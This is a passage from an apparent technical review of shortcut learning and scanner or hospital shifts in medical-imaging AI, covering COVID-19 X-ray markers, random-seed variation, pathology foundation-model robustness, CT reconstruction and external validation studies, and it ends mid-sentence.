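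To look for the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a score. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers, the image edges and the diaphragm, as well as the lungs. They also trained a generative network to turn X-rays of uninfected patients into images resembling those of infected patients, and the reverse. The network changed the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also altered markers and image borders.

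The researchers tested the network most directly by editing the images. They swapped the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The uninfected patient's score rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Almost none of 1,000 random swaps of same-sized patches had as large an effect. The infected patient's score fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the network also relied on other features of that image. The score also rose when the researchers moved an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection.

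The drop in accuracy between datasets remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They made this check because images in scientific papers tend to show striking cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive in patients whose lungs look normal. The result makes shortcuts the most likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out every other difference between the patients.

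Networks can also use differences in contrast and sharpness, which would remain after the markers were cropped out. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Although the training images included no COVID-19 cases, the networks separated infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, they did little better than chance.

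The researchers also trained two networks to detect COVID-19 itself. The one trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections. The other was trained on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in the United States, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and months. Its AUC was 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. Choosing between the two by their internal scores would have favored the first network, even though it did little better than chance on other collections.

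### Networks that differ only in their random seed

The starting values of the two-cue model determined how it behaved at a new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether this happens in real networks. They trained the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that controls the random choices in training.

One of these experiments tested fifty networks on everyday photographs. Their accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A network's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the altered photographs. Larger networks, pretrained on 300 million images, were more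 accurate on the altered photographs but still varied more on them than on the ordinary test.

The medical experiments were smaller. Ten networks, all starting from the same pretrained network, learned to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test images, by more than the smaller sample would explain ($p=0.007$). Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on every camera type in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A hospital with the new camera would therefore get different risk estimates depending on the random seed used in training.

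The evidence from ten networks for skin conditions was weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this. The variation looked systematic only for type IV on a six-step scale from lightest to darkest skin ($p=0.03$). The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

DeGrave's team also worried about chance in training. They examined hundreds of networks to account for it, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

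These results weaken the case for choosing a model by its test score, which is the usual method. Suppose a developer trains ten networks and releases the one with the highest score. The developer can use the test to reject networks that perform badly on familiar images, but among networks with nearly equal scores, the choice may be close to random with respect to accuracy on images from a new camera. A larger test set from the same hospitals would measure accuracy on familiar images more precisely, but it would not solve this problem.

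D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a network on images that differ in a particular way from its training data. In *Exploring Model Generalizability*, Gao compares them to the car industry's crash tests. A stress test can reveal differences between networks that score about the same on the ordinary test, but only for the changes it includes, so a network that passes a test with one new camera may still be inaccurate with another.

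### Network design and simpler models

If the cues come from the training data, changing the network's design may not help much. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, July 2026), the broadest recent comparison of designs over time, used portrait photographs, not medical images. The networks had to classify the sex of American high-school seniors from 37,921 yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The researchers trained each network on portraits up to a certain year and tested it on later ones.

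The medium and large convolutional networks were the most accurate at first, with about 92.8%, but also lost the most accuracy, nearly 14 percentage points on average over the later years. The smallest plain network, which has no built-in way of treating neighbouring pixels as related, lost 7.1 points. Large pretrained networks with fixed parameters lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the details that best separate the groups in one period, such as those around the eyes, are also the first to stop separating them.

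But the convolutional networks were still more accurate on later portraits, at about 79% compared with 62% for the small plain network. The small network also had less accuracy to lose, because it started at 69% and guessing gives 50%. It lost about 37% of its advantage over guessing, while the convolutional networks lost about 32%. Holzinger and Colletti also note that the smallest versions of several designs lost less than the larger ones, so the effects of size and design are hard to separate. Hairstyles and clothing change much more than lungs do, so the figure of 14 points should not be applied to medical scans.

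Medical studies have found no general advantage for simpler models. DeGrave and colleagues repeated their COVID-19 experiment with an older, simpler network and with a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Neither closed the performance gap between datasets. However, the regression used features from a pretrained deep network, so only its last step was simple.

A clearer example comes from genetics, where D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores to predict eye pressure, each using a different selection from groups of closely related genetic variants. The scores performed almost equally well on British participants but varied widely on participants from other backgrounds, and performance in one group hardly predicted performance in the other (a correlation of 0.135). Linear models, like deep networks, can rely on a cue that fails later when several cues predict the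 label equally well in the old data.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison across four chest X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust. Shortcuts are therefore mainly a problem of the data. Deep networks make the problem worse because they can find cues in raw pixels that nobody thought to measure or remove.

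### Measuring reliance in newer models

Many newer systems use a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images, and train only a small classifier on its output. Pedersen and colleagues studied the foundation model MedCLIP, which learned from chest X-rays and medical reports. They tested it on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. A drain is easy to see and appears mostly in patients who have already been diagnosed.

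An earlier convolutional network had an AUC of 0.940 on patients with drains and 0.770 on those without. MedCLIP's AUCs were 0.840 and 0.812, a much smaller gap, partly because it did worse on the patients with drains, who are the easier cases. Its scores were also badly calibrated. The comparison is rough because software produced some of the drain labels. When the researchers inspected five images, they found drains in three that had been marked as having none.

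General-purpose models that handle both text and images also use signs of treatment as clues. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers asked a model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts that most influenced its answers was "wiring", which matched pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

*DDxBasis* (November 2026) measures how much a model relies on a suspected cue by comparing its AUC on cases where the cue points towards the correct diagnosis with its AUC on cases where it points away. For chest X-rays, the gap was 0.225 when the cue was the view, the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient. This is a large effect, though it may not all be due to the view itself. Doctors often use a different view for patients too ill to stand, so the two groups of cases may also differ in how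 hard they are to diagnose.

For three other suspected cues, the gaps were 0.046 or less, below the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. The largest gap involved rotated films, which have black corners. It did not shrink when the researchers filled in the corners, so the classifier was not using them.

Editing images in this way gives stronger evidence than comparing groups of patients, because everything else in the image stays the same. *RoentMod* (2025) extends the idea from markers and corners to diseases. The tool adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray, so researchers can check whether a model's score for another disease changes when it should not.

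### Cues that do little harm

A network's features may reveal the scanner or hospital even if its diagnosis doesn't depend on that information. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that such information is common in the features of models for tissue slides. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), a simple classifier identified the scanner from the features of 11 blood-cell models with at least 99% accuracy. But this does not prove that a model relies on the scanner, according to the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). In an experiment it describes, removing most of the hospital signal from a tissue model lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but lowered the AUC for identifying the disease only from 0.982 to 0.961.

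Removing the signal that identifies a dataset may also fail to help a model that does badly on new data. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) tested eight ways of turning brain MRI scans into features, including four foundation models, on 17 public datasets. Simple classifiers using these features recognised the type of MRI scan well within each dataset, but most failed on a dataset left out of training. None of the four methods tried for removing the signal improved the results.

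The same difference between scan types appeared differently in each dataset's features, so a classifier that had learned it from some datasets used the wrong pattern on the next. A network can therefore fail on new images without relying on any shortcut. The task was not diagnosis, so it is still unknown how often this explains missed disease.

Other shortcuts do affect the diagnosis but keep working at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view almost as well in a new dataset as in the old one. If those cues predict the disease in both places, the external AUC stays high and the test does not expose the shortcut. High accuracy may still be of little use to patients. As Zech and colleagues point out, a network that relies on chest drains could miss a collapsed lung in the emergency department, where patients have not yet been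 treated.

A shortcut can also work for years at one hospital and then fail. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays from the inpatient wards and the emergency department apart without error. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used portable machines from different makers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the machine was a useful clue to the diagnosis. A network that relied on this clue would stay accurate while each department kept its machines. If the hospital replaced them or moved them between departments, the clue could suddenly disappear or become misleading, even though the patients and their disease had not changed.

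## The same patient or tissue imaged in two ways

The two departments at Mount Sinai had different machines but also different patients, so comparing their X-rays could not show how the machines alone affected a network's scores. A paired experiment avoids this problem by using the same patient or tissue for every image. Researchers scan one glass slide on several scanners, or reconstruct one CT scan in several ways, and run the same model on every version. The tissue and the correct diagnosis don't change, so any difference in the output comes from the equipment or its software. In the notation used earlier, only $P(X \mid Z)$ varies.

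### How pairing isolates the equipment

Let $y_{ms}$ be the model's score for specimen $m$ on scanner $s$. It has three parts:

$$y_{ms} = a_m + b_s + e_{ms}.$$

Here $a_m$ is the specimen's own level, $b_s$ is the amount by which the scanner raises or lowers scores on average, and $e_{ms}$ is whatever is specific to that specimen on that scanner. Subtracting the scores of two scans of the same specimen removes $a_m$, which is usually the largest source of variation.

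Suppose $a_m$ has a standard deviation of 1, $e_{ms}$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, and one scanner raises scores by 0.3. If each scanner images a different set of 50 slides, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of 0.20, so chance could easily explain a gap of 0.3. If both scanners image the same 50 slides, the standard error falls to 0.04, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

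Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out in the averages. Suppose a model flags 100 of 400 slides on each scanner, but only 80 are flagged on both. The model then gives different results for 40 slides, even though it flags the same share on each scanner.

An unpaired comparison is less conclusive. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained networks to find dividing cells in 200 breast cancers imaged on four scanners. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from one other scanner. Aubreville attributes the gap purely to the scanner, but each scanner had its own set of tumours, which may account for some of it.

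### Rescanned tissue slides

A digital tissue slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small tiles. A pathology foundation model turns each tile into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. A smaller model then combines the features from all the tiles into a prediction for the slide. The scanner's light source, optics, focus, colour processing and file compression can change the features.

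*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* describes a test on 323 lung-cancer specimens. The researchers scanned each specimen on six scanners, then again on one of the six at half the magnification, producing 2,261 images. They tested five foundation models on predicting from the tissue's appearance whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, using classifiers trained on 1,144 public images.

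To measure disagreement between scanners, the researchers took the standard deviation of each specimen's raw scores across the six scanners, divided it by the size of their average, and averaged the result over specimens. These are the figures for the 224 test specimens:

| Foundation model | AUC | Variation across scanners | Variation across magnifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 | 0.117 |
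| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 | 0.158 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 | 0.116 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 | 0.125 |
| Gigapath | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.174 |

If a specimen's raw scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, its probability of a mutation is about 65% on a scanner one standard deviation below the average and 80% on a scanner one above. A raw score of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%, so borderline specimens have averages near zero. Dividing by those averages inflates the measure, and a few such specimens could largely determine the overall result. The measure therefore doesn't show how many patients would get a different answer.

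Judging robustness by eye can be misleading. Slides from different scanners seemed well mixed on a two-dimensional map of UNI's features, yet UNI's predictions varied more than Phikon's. The smaller model also affects robustness. Replacing simple averaging of H-Optimus-0's tiles with a method that learns which tiles to emphasise reduced variation across scanners from 0.324 to 0.251, with almost no change in AUC.

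*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons by number of slides and models. The researchers took slides from 384 breast cancer patients diagnosed at one Stockholm hospital in 2015 and scanned each slide on five scanners from three manufacturers. They compared 13 pathology models and a network trained on everyday photographs. The classifiers, trained on a separate public collection, predicted the tumour's grade and its status for three routine markers.

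The AUC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the predicted probabilities changed, so a model could be well calibrated on one scanner and not on another. The same threshold would give different sensitivity and specificity on each. None of the 14 models was reliably robust, and being larger, newer or trained on more data did not guarantee robustness. Models trained on both images and text seemed less affected by the scanner, but they were not among the best at the prediction tasks.

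Two of the five devices were the same Hamamatsu model, and their images looked identical, whereas the colours from a Grundium and a Philips scanner clearly differed. The public training slides also came from different patients and laboratories than the Stockholm slides. This difference affects all five scans of a slide alike, so it can lower overall accuracy but doesn't explain why results differ between scanners.

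Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*. They tested six foundation models and a conventional network on 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour. To isolate the scanner's effect, they took eight slides of each kind, all stained in one laboratory, and scanned them on three machines, which gave 335 usable images. They also cut up to 30 thin sections from one tumour of each kind and sent them to 30 British hospital laboratories for staining. They describe the foundation models' robustness to both kinds of variation as encouraging, particularly when the training set included a few slides stained elsewhere.

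The two conclusions are compatible, because Chai and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, the share of slides on which the top-scoring diagnosis is correct. A correct diagnosis whose probability falls from 90% to 60% on another scanner still ranks first, so accuracy doesn't change. Their scanner test may also overstate the models' accuracy on new patients. Most of its slides came from the study's other collections, one of which supplied the training images, so the test and training images may overlap.

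### Why the ranking can survive when probabilities move

A simple model of the features explains how this can happen. Let $z$ be a slide's features on a reference scanner, and let its features on another scanner be $z+b+r$, where $b$ is the same for every slide and $r$ varies from slide to slide. If the classifier's raw score is $w\cdot z+c$, with fixed weights $w$ and a constant $c$, the score on the second scanner is

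$$w\cdot z+c+w\cdot b+w\cdot r.$$

The term $w\cdot b$ moves every score by the same amount, as the upgrade did in the earlier score-shift example, so it changes the probabilities but not the AUC. Only $w\cdot r$ can reorder the slides. If $b$ is perpendicular to $w$, then $w\cdot b$ is zero and the scanner does not change the average score, even if the features identify the scanner perfectly.

Mixing the scanners in one test set would not show the problem clearly either. If half of the patients in the score-shift example were scanned before the upgrade and half after, the AUC over all of them would be about 0.90, only slightly below the 0.92 for each half alone.

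Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, looked for a constant shift in PLISM, a public set of slides with samples from 46 kinds of tissue. PLISM has 91 images, one for each combination of 13 staining recipes and seven scanners. Software has aligned them so that researchers can compare 16,278 matching locations. When Filiot and colleagues plotted H-Optimus-0's features for 225 locations in two dimensions, the points for each scanner formed a similar shape in a different place. This suggests a nearly constant offset between scanners, though a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the other 1,534 dimensions.

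In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) report measurements that test the idea more directly. They used SCORPION, a set of 480 regions from 48 slides, with each region imaged on five scanners. For two foundation models, they measured the average distance between a region's features on a reference scanner and its features on the other four. One correction they tried was subtracting each scanner's average shift, which would reduce the distance to zero if the shift were the same for every region.

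| Correction | Distance, Prost40M | Distance, DistillPath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 17.6 |
| Subtract the scanner's average shift | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Subtract the average shift of other scanners | 15.9 | 15.8 |

Subtracting the scanner's own average shift reduced the distance by 39% in one model and 21% in the other. These percentages somewhat understate the constant part of the shift, because perpendicular distances combine by their squares. The squared distance fell by roughly 63% and 38%. "Nearly constant" therefore describes the shift fairly in the first model but less well in the second. Subtracting an average taken from other scanners helped much less, so a laboratory can't assume that a correction for one scanner will work for another.

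Hou and Huang also tested whether each slide needs its own correction. Their method estimates the shift in one region from other regions of the same slide. When they used regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner, the method lost only 6% to 9% of the improvement, so most of what it corrects is common to all slides from a scanner. They measured features rather than diagnoses, and SCORPION has no clinical grades for checking whether the corrections help patients.

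The effect of changing scanners depends partly on the tissue. In *UWarp*, Schieb, Hadjadji and colleagues (2025) developed software that aligns two scans of a slide to within a thousandth of a millimetre, and used it to compare a breast-cancer model's predictions patch by patch. The difference in predictions between scanners correlated strongly with the density of the tissue in the patch, so a single offset per scanner would not capture this variation. Filiot and colleagues likewise concluded that correcting a foundation model's final features can remove only part of the shift. In H-Optimus-0, the ability to match the same tissue across scanners emerged only in the last few layers.

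Even so, a constant correction can recover a good deal of lost performance. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained small networks to imitate large ones at recognising dividing cells. On a scanner absent from training, one small network had an F1 score of 0.725, against 0.814 for the large network it imitated. Adding one constant to the small network's raw scores raised its F1 to 0.762, as high as it reached with the best threshold chosen using the new scanner's labels.

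Gao and colleagues also found that a scanner's effect can be mistaken for a change in prevalence, as the theory predicts. On one scanner, 35% of the cells in the test were dividing, but the small network flagged only 21%. Standard methods for estimating prevalence from the scores gave 4% to 9%, because they treated the scanner's effect as a real scarcity of dividing cells. The study was not paired, since each scanner had different tumours, but the labels gave the true prevalence.

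### PathoROB and the mark of the hospital

Rescanned slides are scarce, so researchers also measure robustness with ordinary slides from many hospitals. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main benchmark, PathoROB, which tested 20 foundation models on tissue from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index measures whether a model's features reflect the kind of tissue more than the hospital it came from.

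For each tile, software finds the tiles with the most similar features and counts two groups of them. Let $SO$ be the number with the same tissue class but from another hospital, and $OS$ the number with another class but from the same hospital. As *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) sets out, the index is

$$\text{RI}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS},$$

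with the counts added up over all tiles. If there are 15 of the first kind for every 5 of the second, the index is 0.75. At 1, hospital similarity never outweighs tissue similarity in this count; at 0.5, the two are equally strong.

According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), reports deficits in all 20. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) had already used a simpler version of the index and found that tissue outweighed hospital in only one of ten models, Virchow2. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital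 that the model associated with healthy tissue.

Hospitals differ in their patients, surgery and staining as well as their scanners, so a low index doesn't show that the scanner is the cause. One part of PathoROB contains lymph-node tissue from five Dutch centres, three of which used the same model of scanner. Filiot and colleagues found that in the features of Phikon-v2, those three centres formed a single cluster, while the two with other scanners each formed their own. If staining or patients had been the main cause, the three centres would probably have separated as well.

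Phikon-v2's index on that tissue was just 0.019, but such a low index need not mean poor accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* describes adjusting seven foundation models on PLISM images so that the same tissue would have similar features with any scanner or stain. Averaged over PathoROB's three datasets, Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.470 to 0.836, and the other six models' indices rose too. But the accuracy of a simple classifier that labels each tile by its nearest neighbours changed by at most half a percentage point.

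The adjustment had a clearer effect on matching. Given a tile from one scanner, the original models picked out the same tissue from 256 candidates on another scanner 75% to 98% of the time, and the adjusted models did so at least 99% of the time. Across stains, the rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The test used the same tissue locations as the adjustment, but new combinations of scanner and stain. A laboratory can't easily restain a slide, so PLISM uses neighbouring sections for the different stains. These sections don't contain exactly the same cells, so stains are probably less disruptive than the lower figures suggest.

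### One CT scan, several reconstructions

CT allows an even stricter comparison because a computer can make several images from one set of raw measurements. The patient doesn't need a second scan, and any movement from breathing or heartbeat is the same in every image.

The classic method is filtered back projection. The scanner measures how much X-ray energy the body absorbs along many lines at each angle $\theta$. Let $P_\theta(\omega)$ be the strength of detail at frequency $\omega$ in those measurements, where high frequencies correspond to fine detail. For parallel X-rays, the image at point $(x,y)$ is

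$$f(x,y)=\int_0^{\pi}\!\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}P_\theta(\omega)\,|\omega|\,W(\omega)\,e^{2\pi i\omega(x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta)}\,d\omega\,d\theta.$$

The factor $|\omega|$ corrects the blur that would result from smearing the measurements back across the image, but it also amplifies noise. The reconstruction kernel determines $W(\omega)$. A smooth kernel, often called "standard" or "soft", suppresses high frequencies and the noise in them. A sharp kernel, such as "bone", keeps the high frequencies, which makes edges crisper and the image grainier.

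Iterative reconstruction starts with a provisional image, calculates the measurements that image would have produced, compares them with the actual measurements and adjusts the image, usually over several rounds. It reduces noise, and the operator can often choose its strength. Deep-learning reconstruction uses a network trained to produce low-noise images from noisy data. A diagnostic network may therefore receive images that another company's network has already altered, and an update to either network can change the result.

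Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Convolution kernel and iterative reconstruction affect the diagnostic performance of radiomics and deep learning*, tested how much these choices matter. They reconstructed CT scans of 215 lung tumours from 183 patients in six ways, with a sharp or a smooth kernel and iterative reconstruction at 0%, 30% or 60% strength. They trained a separate deep network on each version of 171 tumours to distinguish invasive cancers from earlier stages, and tested each network on all six versions of the other 44. They did the same with radiomics, using logistic regression on 1,301 hand-designed features such as measures of shape and texture.

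The table gives the lowest and highest AUC over the three strengths of iterative reconstruction in the test images.

| Training images | Deep network, sharp test images | Deep network, smooth test images | Radiomics, sharp test images | Radiomics, smooth test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, 0% | 0.830–0.869 | 0.749–0.760 | 0.915–0.930 | 0.830–0.876 |
| Sharp, 30% | 0.793–0.839 | 0.712–0.715 | 0.847–0.911 | 0.800–0.828 |
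| Sharp, 60% | 0.765–0.800 | 0.691–0.702 | 0.874–0.935 | 0.845–0.852 |
| Smooth, 0% | 0.954–0.961 | 0.845–0.861 | 0.904–0.919 | 0.911–0.926 |
| Smooth, 30% | 0.867–0.880 | 0.769–0.784 | 0.893–0.926 | 0.911–0.915 |
| Smooth, 60% | 0.959–0.972 | 0.902–0.911 | 0.880–0.906 | 0.885–0.915 |

Changing the kernel clearly altered the deep networks' AUC, unlike changing the slide scanner. The strength of iterative reconstruction in the test images had a smaller effect, changing the AUC by less than 0.05 for a given network and kernel.

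All six networks did better on sharp images than on smooth ones, even when trained on smooth images. A mismatch with the training images therefore can't be the whole problem, and the sharp images may have contained more useful detail. Similarly, *Mind the Gap* (2022), a study of tumour outlining on slides from several scanners, found that every model did worst on the same scanner, although all of them had trained on its images. A difference in accuracy between paired images can therefore reflect how informative each image is as well as how unfamiliar it is.

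Zhao and colleagues concluded that deep learning was more susceptible than radiomics to these settings. The difference was clear among models trained on smooth images, where the deep networks' AUCs varied by 0.07 to 0.12 across the six test versions and the radiomics models' by less than 0.04. Among models trained on sharp images, the two methods varied by similar amounts. The deep network was still inconsistent when trained on all six versions together, with AUCs ranging from 0.763 to 0.928, compared with 0.908 to 0.950 for radiomics.

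The comparison favoured radiomics in two ways. A radiologist outlined each tumour on one version and the researchers copied that outline to the other five, so the radiomics features always came from the same region. The deep network learned from scratch on only 171 tumours, and one trained on more data might be steadier.

The test set was also small, with 17 invasive tumours and 27 others, so an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. Comparing one network's results on two versions of the images is more precise than this margin suggests, because both versions show the same tumours. Comparing networks trained on different versions is less reliable, because the random seed can also make them differ. That may be why the network trained on smooth images at 30% strength did worse than those at 0% and 60%. All the scans came from one GE machine, so the figures should not be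 applied to deep-learning reconstruction or to photon-counting CT, a newer technique that counts individual X-ray photons and measures their energy.

### An ultrasound update that helped some models

New imaging software can also improve a model's results. Shear-wave elastography is an ultrasound technique that measures how fast a vibration travels through tissue. Vibrations travel faster in stiff tissue, and breast cancers tend to be stiff. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning models*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied an update that widened the range of speeds the machine could measure, which helps with very stiff or very small lumps.

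The researchers trained four models on 1,288 women examined with the original software and tested them on 385 other patients. A doctor measured each of the 385 with both the original and the updated software, so the comparison was paired. This was less strict than reconstructing one CT scan twice, because the doctor measured separately with each version and could have placed the probe slightly differently.

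| Model | AUC, original software | AUC, updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS | 0.894 | 0.847 |

The first two models improved ($p<0.001$), and the third got worse, though the evidence for that is weaker ($p=0.045$). The researchers set aside the fourth, a support vector machine, because its scores were poorly calibrated. None of the four models was a deep network. Their inputs were a few numbers, chiefly the patient's age and the wave speeds, so the study can't show how a deep network that takes images as input would respond to an update.

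Matching the software used in training isn't always best. The average speed was about 4.0 metres per second among the training patients. Among the test patients, it was about 3.0 with the original software and 4.9 with the updated software. Keeping the original software would not have reproduced the training data, because the patients had changed too. The updated software measured something closer to the property that separates cancers from harmless lumps, and two of the models benefited.

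A model with a higher AUC may not lead to better decisions at every threshold. Cai and colleagues calculated net benefit, which weighs the cancers found against the unnecessary treatments or biopsies. For logistic regression, the updated software had a higher net benefit at thresholds from 19% to 61% and from 67% to 89%. It had no advantage below 19%, and these low thresholds are relevant when missing a cancer is much worse than doing an extra biopsy.

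### From a paired difference to a rate of decline

A paired difference doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice, and neither does a loss of accuracy at another hospital. A laboratory that keeps one scanner for ten years may never encounter the change that Thiringer and colleagues measured, while one that divides its slides between two scanners encounters it every day, even if its models aren't getting worse over time.

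The size of the effect may not be typical either. Researchers often choose scanners from competing manufacturers so that the images vary widely, whereas many hospitals replace a machine with a newer one from the same maker or only update its software. A hospital may also adjust the threshold when it installs a scanner, which would remove much of the harm from a constant shift. On the other hand, rescanning leaves out changes that could reduce accuracy further. Hou and Huang point out that it starts from slides that are already prepared, so it doesn't test differences in cutting or staining the tissue. To estimate a yearly loss of accuracy from paired results, a hospital would need a dated record of its equipment changes and a paired test of each one.

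## Tests on other hospitals, scanners and patient groups

A hospital that installs a model differs from the one that supplied the training images in its scanners, patients, mix of diseases and doctors' habits. Researchers measure the combined effect of these differences by external validation, which means training a network on images from one place and testing it on images from another.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested algorithms on images from outside sources. Of the 86 algorithms, more than 80% did worse on the outside images and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* By chance alone, only about half would have done worse, so the losses are real. But distribution shift may not cause all of them. When developers publish the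 best-scoring of many versions, its internal score is partly luck that wouldn't carry over to new images, even from the same hospital.

An external test can also be too easy. Pearson reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that one algorithm was tested on outside images from a public breast-ultrasound collection that contained "very straightforward examples". Performance still drops in newer studies. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) reviewed work published between January 2022 and June 2025 and found that specificity was up to 24% lower in external tests, although sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of them.

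### Brain bleeds in test collections and in clinics

*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined 45 studies of software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans, and compared results on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test images, with results in clinical use. Sensitivity in clinical use was 6.6 percentage points lower for research algorithms and 7.7 points lower for commercial systems. The abstract gives the loss as 7–8%, which is relative to the benchmark sensitivity. Together, these figures imply that the sensitivity of commercial systems fell from about 95% to 87%, so they missed about 13 of every 100 bleeds instead of 5.

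The research algorithms' AUC stayed stable, as it would if all their scores had dropped equally. An equal drop can't fully explain the commercial systems' results, because it would have raised their specificity, which instead fell by 3.2 points. Harder cases may be part of the reason. The commercial systems lost the most sensitivity, 13.4 points, on epidural bleeds, which lie just inside the skull, though only four studies of commercial systems reported on these.

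The comparison is between groups of studies rather than the same software before and after a move. Sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100% across individual studies, so some of the gap may come from differences in the algorithms each group included. The software could still be useful despite the loss. In the clinical workflows that Alhasan and colleagues analysed, the time to notify doctors of a critical case fell from 75 minutes to 32.

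### MRI, X-ray and CT compared

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, divided each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained a network on each part, and tested both networks on both parts. They repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds. By their count, performance fell in all but three of fourteen settings, though their results table lists only thirteen.

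The table below shows how much each network's AUC changed between test images from the manufacturer it was trained on and test images from the other manufacturer. The last column averages the changes in the two directions.

| Images and task | First network | Second network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, tumour | −0.286 (trained on Siemens) | −0.035 (others) | −0.16 |
| Breast MRI, later-stage cancer | −0.072 (GE) | +0.005 (Siemens) | −0.03 |
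| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | −0.018 (maker "3") | −0.116 (maker "5") | −0.07 |
| Lung CT, malignant nodule | −0.032 (GE) | −0.048 (others) | −0.04 |
| Kidney CT, tumour | not listed | −0.056 (others) | – |
| Head and neck CT, tumour | −0.018 (GE) | −0.015 (others) | −0.02 |
| Throat CT, virus-related cancer | +0.002 (GE) | +0.013 (Toshiba) | +0.01 |

The mean change across all results was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that this order reflects how much the settings vary. An MRI operator chooses the timing of the radio pulses and the angle by which they tip the protons' magnetism, and these choices change the contrast between tissues. X-ray images depend on the beam's energy, dose and angle. CT settings such as slice thickness and dose also matter, but hospitals have standardised them much more. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation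 by varying the settings.

The order itself is also uncertain. A single network's change in AUC combines two things: the mismatch between scanners, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of test images. Let $A_{jk}$ be the AUC of a network trained on manufacturer $j$ and tested on manufacturer $k$. A simple model is

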